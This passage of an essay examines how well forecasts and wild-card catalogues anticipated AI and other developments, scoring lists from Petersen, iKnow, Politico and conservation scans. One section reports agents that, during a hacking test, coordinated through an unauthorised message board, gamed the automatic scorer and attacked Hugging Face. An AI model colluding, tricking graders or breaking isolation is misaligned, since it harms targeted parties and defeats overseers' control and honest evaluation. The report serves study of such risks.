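So this was not even a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' measure. The loss would have had to fall about 14 times as fast to get ten years ahead in that time. Adding up nine months is also generous, because AI Impacts compares each new record with the one before, and OpenAI made this progress over several models.

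The result depends on which years set the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 differed little from GPT-4, which came almost three years earlier. If the old rate came from that period alone and was 0.01 a year, the same fall would be 11 years ahead of trend and would count as moderate. This choice can matter a lot. The Great Eastern, a steamship of 1858, was about 400 years ahead of the trend in ship sizes if growth was exponential, but only 11 to 13 years ahead on a curve that was already accelerating.

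The old rate may also have been unusually slow. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, much of the acceleration is OpenAI catching up. Anthropic's figures fit this explanation fairly well. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, and that it had kept falling while OpenAI's was almost flat. The two companies use different data, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared.

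The measurement may account for some of the flatness. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Larger pieces are harder to predict, so without a correction the change would have hidden some of the progress made in those years. Mowshowitz mentions this concern, and the philosopher Toby Ord's suspicion that the curve's shape is an artefact, but doubts that an artefact explains the shape.

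METR's finding is best described as a change in the rate of progress, which may matter more than a jump. Grace noticed sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 trends, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump, though this quick count still needs checking. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76, that would take around three years at the old rate and about five or six months at the new one. A government that planned for three years would have missed its chance to prepare, even though no single model had jumped ten years ahead of any trend.

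Pachocki's proposal connects such an observation to a decision. AI companies would set common limits based partly on loss, and none would pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea but objects that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems. Techkoll quotes Kaplan's evidence that large-scale reinforcement learning made models much more capable but hardly changed their loss.

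Other measures support Kaplan's objection. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four measures of capability sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At OpenAI, loss barely moved in that period. In early 2026, loss fell quickly while two broad indexes of capability showed no break. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long answers, and that improving at this would raise test scores without lowering loss. Until someone confirms this hypothesis, a planner who has listed falling loss as the sign of a coming change should also list at least one test of what models can do.

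### Ideas that nobody can explain yet

The four steps could make ideas drift back towards the present, which strange exercises were meant to prevent, because a panel that asks for a causal path will reject what it can't explain. Virmajoki thinks scenarios drift in the same way. Hauptman and Steinmüller complain that "plausible" often means only that an idea fits the pictures of the future people already share. They add that Delphi surveys often deliberately disregard opinions far from the majority, although such an opinion may be a weak signal.

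One of AI Impacts' ten events shows that this worry is justified. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only when it is very cold. Grace recounts that physicists thought a 1957 theory ruled out superconductors above about 30 kelvin, or −243°C. In 1986 researchers found one at around that limit in a ceramic, a material few people would have tried. The next year they found another ceramic that superconducted above 90 kelvin, about 140 years ahead of the trend.

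In 1985 a panel would probably have rejected this idea at the second step, though the panel could have completed the other three. The idea contradicted the assumption that superconducting magnets need liquid helium, which is expensive. Confirmation that a material superconducts at or above 30 kelvin would have made the idea more likely. A hospital could have used the idea to decide how long a helium contract to sign.

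A panel can therefore keep a separate list of ideas that fail only because nobody can explain how they would happen. Each entry needs a date, the assumption it breaks and the observation that would reopen it. The panel spends no money preparing for these ideas, and it doesn't rank them by plausibility because that would apply the same filter again. Ilmola and Kuusi's rule for finding weak signals, a low average rating with wide disagreement, would be a good way to choose entries. With such a list, the 1986 ceramic would have reopened the question about a year before the big jump.

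Almost none of the ideas on the list will happen, so keeping each one must take little time. Checking 500 ideas once a year, for five minutes each, takes about 42 hours. It is harder to tell a missing explanation from a good reason why something can't happen. The invisibility spray conflicts with well-tested knowledge of how light travels, while the 30-kelvin limit came from applying a theory to the materials physicists knew. That difference is clear now, but a panel in 1985 might have heard equally confident experts say that both the spray and exceeding the limit were impossible. Because a check takes only five minutes a year, the panel could have kept the spray on the list as well. It should not have deleted entries just because they were old, since 29 years passed between the theory and the ceramic.

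## How past wild cards and scans compare with what happened

Futurists have published dated lists of strange ideas for decades, and these can be checked against later events. One success in a list of 1,000 entries means very little, because if each entry had a 1 per cent chance of resembling some later event, about ten would do so. Defenders of the lists still like to point to an entry that came true, such as a pandemic.

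### What a fair score needs

A prediction can be proved wrong if it names an event and a deadline. Suppose a compiler of wild cards wrote in 2016 that an AI system would read most of a country's breast scans without a radiologist by the end of 2026. Readers could check that claim once the deadline passed, but they could never disprove a vaguer one, such as that machines would astonish the medical profession.

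The scorer also has to count every entry, including forgotten ones, and compare the results with those of a more ordinary list. If 3 of the compiler's 20 entries came true, and so did 3 of 20 ideas copied from newspapers published the month the list was compiled, the compiler's imagination did not improve the score.

Even a well-worded list of rare events is hard to score. Goodwin and Wright, in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, want forecasters to be calibrated. For example, it should rain on 10 per cent of the days to which they give a 10 per cent chance of rain. Weather forecasters can manage this because they soon learn whether it rained. Life insurers get much slower feedback, since a customer they should have turned down may die 20 years into a 25-year policy. Someone who gives a wild card a 1 per cent chance in a decade may retire without learning whether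 that estimate was accurate.

Even a long list of wild cards is a weaker test of the compiler's probabilities than one might expect. Suppose a compiler gives each of 100 independent wild cards a 1 per cent chance of happening within a decade, when the true chance is 3 per cent. On average three will happen instead of one, but there is a 19 per cent chance that no more than one will, in which case the compiler will look well calibrated.

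The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, has trouble with rare events too. It takes the gap between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), squares it and averages the results, so a lower score is better. If 3 of 100 events happen, the scores are:

| Probability given to every event | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0300 |
| 1% | 0.0295 |
| 3% | 0.0291 |

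A forecaster who called all 100 events impossible does almost as well as one who got the rate exactly right. A logarithmic score would score them very differently, because the penalty for calling an event impossible is infinite if it happens. But it needs probabilities, which most catalogues don't give.

Experts also find ways to avoid learning from their mistakes. Goodwin and Wright cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected 82,361 political and economic forecasts and found that the experts were good at making excuses such as "my timing was just off". If an entry has no date, no one can show that it failed to happen on time.

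### Petersen's seven entries

In *Wild Cards*, Petersen named three wild cards and four developments that could trigger one. In the AI entry, computers and robots "increasingly possess attributes of sentient beings". Petersen gave no date and didn't say which attributes would count. A generous reader could have called the entry true on the day it appeared, because Sony's robot dog, on sale since 1999, responded to its owner, but a stricter reader could call it false even today because nobody has shown that a machine feels anything.

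The other entries are similar:

| Entry | Generous reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, cheap and unlimited energy | True: solar power became cheap | False: no source is unlimited, and no single breakthrough brought it |
| An epidemic that decimates a major part of the population | True: Covid-19 | False: it killed roughly 0.2 per cent of people in its first two years |
| Africa changes rapidly, towards either anarchy or prosperity | True: countries have gone both ways | Cannot fail, so earns no credit |
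| Water shortages raise regional tension | True | No date or threshold |
| Machines gain attributes of sentient beings | True | No date or threshold |
| Molecular manufacturing becomes widespread | False | False |
| Contact with non-human intelligence | False | False |

The score is five out of seven or nothing, depending on who reads the list.

Petersen did make a few claims with dates. One was that most major diseases, such as cancer, could be curable within two decades if genetic engineering kept advancing. In 2020 cancer still killed nearly 10 million people. Petersen also expected as many as seven communication constellations, each with hundreds of satellites, soon after the turn of the century. The companies planning them mostly failed or scaled back, and anyone who had invested in 2001 would have lost their money. The first constellation of that size, Starlink, came about twenty years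 late.

### AI in iKnow's technology lists

In the 2011 iKnow handbook, Ravetz and colleagues listed five wild cards and five weak signals for each subject. Four of these lists cover technology and its risks, so they are a good place to look for mentions of AI.

| List | Entries about AI | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Technological security, hazard and risk | 1 of 10 | Robot swarms that organise their own cooperation |
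| Innovation, knowledge and technology | 0 of 10 | |
| Science, technology and ethics | 1 of 10 | Robots and virtual agents with human social skills |
| Information and communication technologies | 1 or 2 of 10 | Software that turns thoughts into a draft, and perhaps personalised information that isolates people |

That makes three or four entries out of 40, and nanotechnology also has four. iKnow took many of its ideas from EU-funded research, and the EU had a separate €3.5 billion programme for nanotechnology and materials, so the lists probably reflect what European laboratories were already doing. The handbook includes some AI elsewhere, such as driverless cars.

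The entry about drafting imagines software like Microsoft Word that takes thoughts straight from the brain and structures them into "coherent text draft form". Anyone can now type a few rough notes into ChatGPT and get a coherent draft. Reading the thoughts is harder. In 2023 researchers at Stanford used a brain implant to turn a paralysed woman's attempts to speak into text at 62 words a minute, but the technology is not yet sold for office use.

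A scorer could count this entry as a hit, half a hit or a miss. It matters more to a planner that the entry treats the drafting as an extra feature of a brain-reading machine. A planner who took it seriously in 2011 would have watched brain-implant makers and probably missed the researchers training neural networks on text.

The entry on social skills has a similar problem. It warns that coding these skills into virtual agents by hand could take decades of programmers' time. That estimate may have been right, but developers instead trained language models to converse using huge amounts of text.

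Personalised information that traps people in a false picture of the world is a better match for what happened, but it was also a common worry at the time. Eli Pariser's *The Filter Bubble*, a popular book on the same danger, came out in the same year, so a list drawn from popular new books would have included it too.

Some of the entries without AI show other ways in which scoring goes wrong:

- A wild card in which the EU ends animal testing for medicines and cosmetics came half true. The EU banned the sale of cosmetics newly tested on animals in 2013, but it had passed the law ten years earlier.
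- A weak signal reports microbes that thrive on arsenic, a NASA-backed discovery of 2010. Later experiments contradicted it, and the journal *Science* retracted the paper in 2025.
- A weak signal about one-litre satellites has held up well. More than 2,000 satellites of this type have flown, many of them built by universities and small companies.
- A wild card called "Cyber crusade" has a description about cold fusion in one list, apparently by mistake, so nobody can say what would count as a hit.

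Another list in the handbook includes 21 December 2012, when a cycle of the Maya calendar ended. According to the entry, a crucial event would happen around that date, possibly a spiritual transformation, the collapse of the world or "just a new economic cycle". The world didn't collapse, but the prediction is hard to test despite its exact date, because a defender could point to some economic change as the new cycle.

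### The 2020 list and the attack on Hugging Face

Kokotajlo published the list of developments behind the "Generate Future" button in June 2020. Six years later, four of them make the list look impressive. One is a convincing real-world failure of alignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend.

| Development on the list | What existed by June 2020 | What happened later |
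|---|---|---|
| Software that completes code | Tabnine, a programming tool, had done this with a neural network since 2019 | GitHub Copilot brought it to many more programmers from 2021 |
| Powerful theorem provers | A program had settled an open problem in algebra in 1996 | AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids, in September 2026 |
| Automated discovery of software flaws outpaces automated defence | Programs had competed to find and repair flaws in a 2016 contest | A Google AI agent found an unknown flaw in the database program SQLite in 2024, but it is unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more |
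| A convincing alignment failure | An AI playing a boat-racing game had gone round in circles collecting points instead of finishing | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 |

The middle column matters because Kokotajlo had evidence to work from. The list left out anything that seemed implausible, and each of these entries extended something AI researchers had already seen. The entries were still useful to readers who hadn't been following the field.

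The list can't have a proper hit rate yet. Its more than forty developments are supposed to happen before advanced AI arrives, so successes can be counted as they happen, but a development such as accurate brain scanning can't be counted as a miss until then. Kokotajlo also warned that the criteria for deciding whether something had happened were ambiguous.

The alignment entry shows the ambiguity, since some people found the boat race convincing in 2016 and others found none of the later examples convincing. The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, would satisfy almost any definition. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack, which lasted several days.

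The agents were taking a test of hacking skill in separate, supposedly isolated computing environments. About 1,200 of them used the board to help each other cheat, and about 700 joined the attack, most often to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, summarised the findings in a post with the same title.

Another investigator, Cotra, works professionally on risks from AI but still found the incident far more severe than expected (*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, 2026). After reading OpenAI's first account of it, Cotra had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately to steal the answers. In fact, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and several had ended their own attempts at the test to get information for the others.

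Kokotajlo's entry therefore counts as a hit for the category but not for the features that surprised Cotra, because it doesn't mention agents that cooperate or make sacrifices for each other. iKnow's entry about robot swarms does mention cooperation, but it describes physical robots that might arrive "soon" after 2011. Someone who combined the two entries today could make the catalogues look prophetic, but nobody seems to have combined them beforehand.

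Goodwin and Wright suggest estimating a probability for each step that leads up to a rare event, because the steps are often more common than the event. One step that led up to the attack was agents leaving each other messages without permission. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI later said that its agents had been doing this during training since May. A company that had listed this step and looked for it could have scored that part of the forecast two months before the attack, early enough for the result to change a decision.

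Cotra's article makes a new forecast that by about the end of February 2027, the most capable agents will probably be able to keep a hidden, unauthorised operation running inside an AI company. The outcome will be hard to score because a successful operation would go undetected.

### Lists for a single year

Annual lists solve the problem of dates. In January 2025 the American magazine Politico published 15 "black swans" for the year by futurists, scientists and foreign-policy analysts. Politico asked them for unlikely episodes that weren't yet on the radar but would upend American life. Breaking Nasdaq's *Black swans for 2025* names eight of the entries, which compare with events as follows:

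| Entry | What happened in 2025 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A secret deal between Russia, the US, Iran and Israel on Iranian nuclear weapons | Israel and the US bombed Iran's nuclear sites | Miss |
| The largest cyberattack in history | Hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, then a record for cryptocurrency | Depends on the measure |
| An alliance between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping | A trade war, then a truce | Miss |
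| A major epidemic | No new pandemic | Miss |
| A market collapse and global panic | US shares fell 12 per cent in four trading days in April, then recovered to a new high by the end of June | Depends on the wording |
| The overthrow of Alexander Lukashenko in Belarus | Lukashenko began another term | Miss |
| A breakthrough in quantum computing | Several companies announced advances, but none broke ordinary encryption | Depends on the wording |
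| Clashes in the US over state boundaries | None of any size | Miss |

Of the eight black swans on the list, five were misses, three are arguable and none was a clear hit. This is a respectable result for a list of unlikely events, since a list with regular hits would be a list of fairly likely events. If each of the eight had an independent 5 per cent chance of happening, there would be a 66 per cent chance that none did.

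Politico's introduction nevertheless encouraged readers to judge the exercise by its successes. The Glittering Eye's *Non-Predictions* quotes a passage saying that "a number of predictions" from the previous year had turned out well. To calculate a success rate, readers would also need to know how many had not. The introduction also said that the new scenarios "may or may not take place", a statement that no outcome could contradict.

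The cyberattack is the entry most relevant to AI. The Digital Speaker's *Black Swan 2025* describes the scenario as attackers using AI to set off a global financial panic, and nothing like that happened in 2025. Marcus, an AI researcher and one of Politico's contributors, discussed the entry in a newsletter. A reader replied that a record attack would have been a safe prediction even without AI, because hacks of American health records had increased every year since the government required hospitals to keep them electronically.

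A fair score for a prediction of record cyberattack damage depends on how likely a record already was. If the damage varied at random with no trend, the chance that one year would exceed each of the previous 20 would be 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. If the damage has risen nearly every year, a surprise-free projection would also show another record.

Saxo Bank in Denmark writes more precise entries. Two of its "outrageous predictions" for 2025 were that the AI chip maker Nvidia would become worth twice as much as Apple and that the United States would tax AI data centres because of rising electricity prices. Both were easy to check and turned out to be wrong. Nvidia did overtake Apple, but at the end of the year it was worth only about an eighth more. The bank doesn't present these as its real forecasts, so the misses don't count against its analysts.

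*From Humanoid Soldiers to an IRGC Coup* (2025), by the consultancy Wikistrat, similarly presents five wild cards for 2026 as stress tests, not predictions. They include Chinese humanoid robots on the battlefield and a revolt against automation in America's old industrial states. In both, people decide how to use or resist the machines. Seven months after publication, the agents at OpenAI organised an attack that no person had ordered.

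An organisation can fairly say that a stress test need not come true, but it then can't claim credit when one does. It should instead report what its clients changed after the test.

By contrast, the annual State of AI Report publishes predictions and grades them a year later. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) contains nine, including one that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a rule on who is liable when an AI agent buys something and the customer disputes it. By late 2027, anyone will be able to look up whether either company has done so.

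### Fifteen conservation issues, ten years later

Conservation scientists have done one of the few systematic reviews of an old scan. In 2009 a group led by the ecologist William Sutherland chose 15 little-known issues that might have large effects on wildlife. Ten years later the group went through the scientific literature and the news to see how each had developed:

| Development by 2019 | Issues |
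|---|---|
| Widespread attention and effects | 5 |
| Moderate effects | 6 |
| Low effects | 1 |
| Had not emerged | 3 |

The five most successful issues included microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile sensors to monitor the environment. Eleven of the 15 issues, or 73 per cent, had at least moderate effects. This is a much better record than that of the annual lists, partly because the scanners had the easier task of looking for changes that had already begun rather than sudden events that people considered unlikely. Microplastics, for example, had been the subject of a well-known paper in 2004.

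The group published its misses along with its hits, which few futurists do. But it graded its own work and had no second list for comparison. It could have graded the issues it rejected in 2009 the same way, though only a large difference would have been convincing. If 7 of 15 rejected issues had at least moderate effects, luck alone would produce a gap as wide as 11 against 7 in the scan's favour about 13 per cent of the time.

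*Conservation issues on the horizon* (2019), published on the Applied Ecologist's Blog after ten annual scans, explains that the organisers balance novelty against a realistic chance of significant effects when choosing issues. Specific issues, such as invasive lionfish colonising the Atlantic, have done better than vague, familiar ones. A conservation agency can train divers to remove lionfish, but it is hard to know what to do about invasive species in general.

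The organisers also admit that they have struggled to find people who understand a wide range of new technologies. The knowledge of the people doing a scan limits how broad it can be, which may be one reason AI took up so little of iKnow's lists.

### Forecasters who gave numbers

Conventional forecasters have a poor recent record on AI. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting world politics, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while company leaders were somewhat too optimistic.

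| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the FrontierMath test | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a person takes | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

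Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters about both tests, but still predicted scores that were far too low. One reason was that Todd mistook small gains at low scores for almost no progress. Todd now thinks that doubling a score from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20 per cent.

The largest error was about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize for each. Their median estimate was about 2054. AI solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, was one of the few people to predict such rapid progress. Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

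Conventional forecasts were sometimes accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey covering a single year. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the median was 60 per cent and the result was 72.6. The main miss was on Cybench, a hacking test, where the median was 20 points too low.

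The two reviews are compatible. People in the one-year survey had less time to be wrong, and the best FrontierMath score had already jumped to 24 per cent. Todd's review covers forecasts that mostly looked further ahead, and it took place after unusually fast progress. Most forecasters underestimated what AI could do and how much companies would pay for it, but they correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output by now.

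### Whether the catalogues did better or were only vaguer

Petersen's entry never turned out to be too cautious only because it contained no number. Suppose three people in 2025 predicted how well AI would do at mathematics by the end of 2026. The first said the best score on FrontierMath would be 32 per cent, the second said AI would get much better, and the third said progress would astonish the experts. The score reached 94 per cent, so the first person was wrong by 62 points and the other two can say they were right.

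They could have said the same at 50 per cent. A university deciding in 2025 whether to redesign its mathematics degree would have learned more from the number. Although it was much too low, the university could have planned to reconsider at a score of, say, 40 per cent, which would have happened by the end of that year.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025, describes month by month how AI might come to outperform people within a few years. Todd reports that events have since moved at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace it describes, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts in the review, although many readers thought it far-fetched. Its revenue forecast was too low. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion.

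The scenario came from extending measured trends and asking what would follow if AI sped up AI research, not from trying to be absurd. But a reader who rejected everything that sounded fantastic would have discarded both the scenario and Schmidt's forecast, and kept the survey answer of 2054.

Hit rates alone may also understate the value of strange lists. Suppose 10 of 100 entries on a conventional list come true, but only 2 of 100 on a strange one. If the conventional list lacks those two events, a planner who reads both lists learns of 12 events instead of 10. If it already includes them, the strange list adds only false alarms. A strange list should therefore be judged by how many of its hits a conventional list from the same year would have missed.

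By that count, the catalogues had little success on AI. Kokotajlo's four successes had clear forerunners by 2020, Pariser was writing about personalised information in 2011, and Kahn and Wiener had listed computers as intellectual collaborators more than thirty years before Petersen's article. The evidence for the conservation scan is stronger. Its organisers checked 12 conservation organisations' awareness of the 15 issues and their involvement in them. Both had increased for most of the issues since 2009, so the scan had picked subjects that the organisations were not yet paying full attention to. It found them by asking for issues that were both new and realistic.
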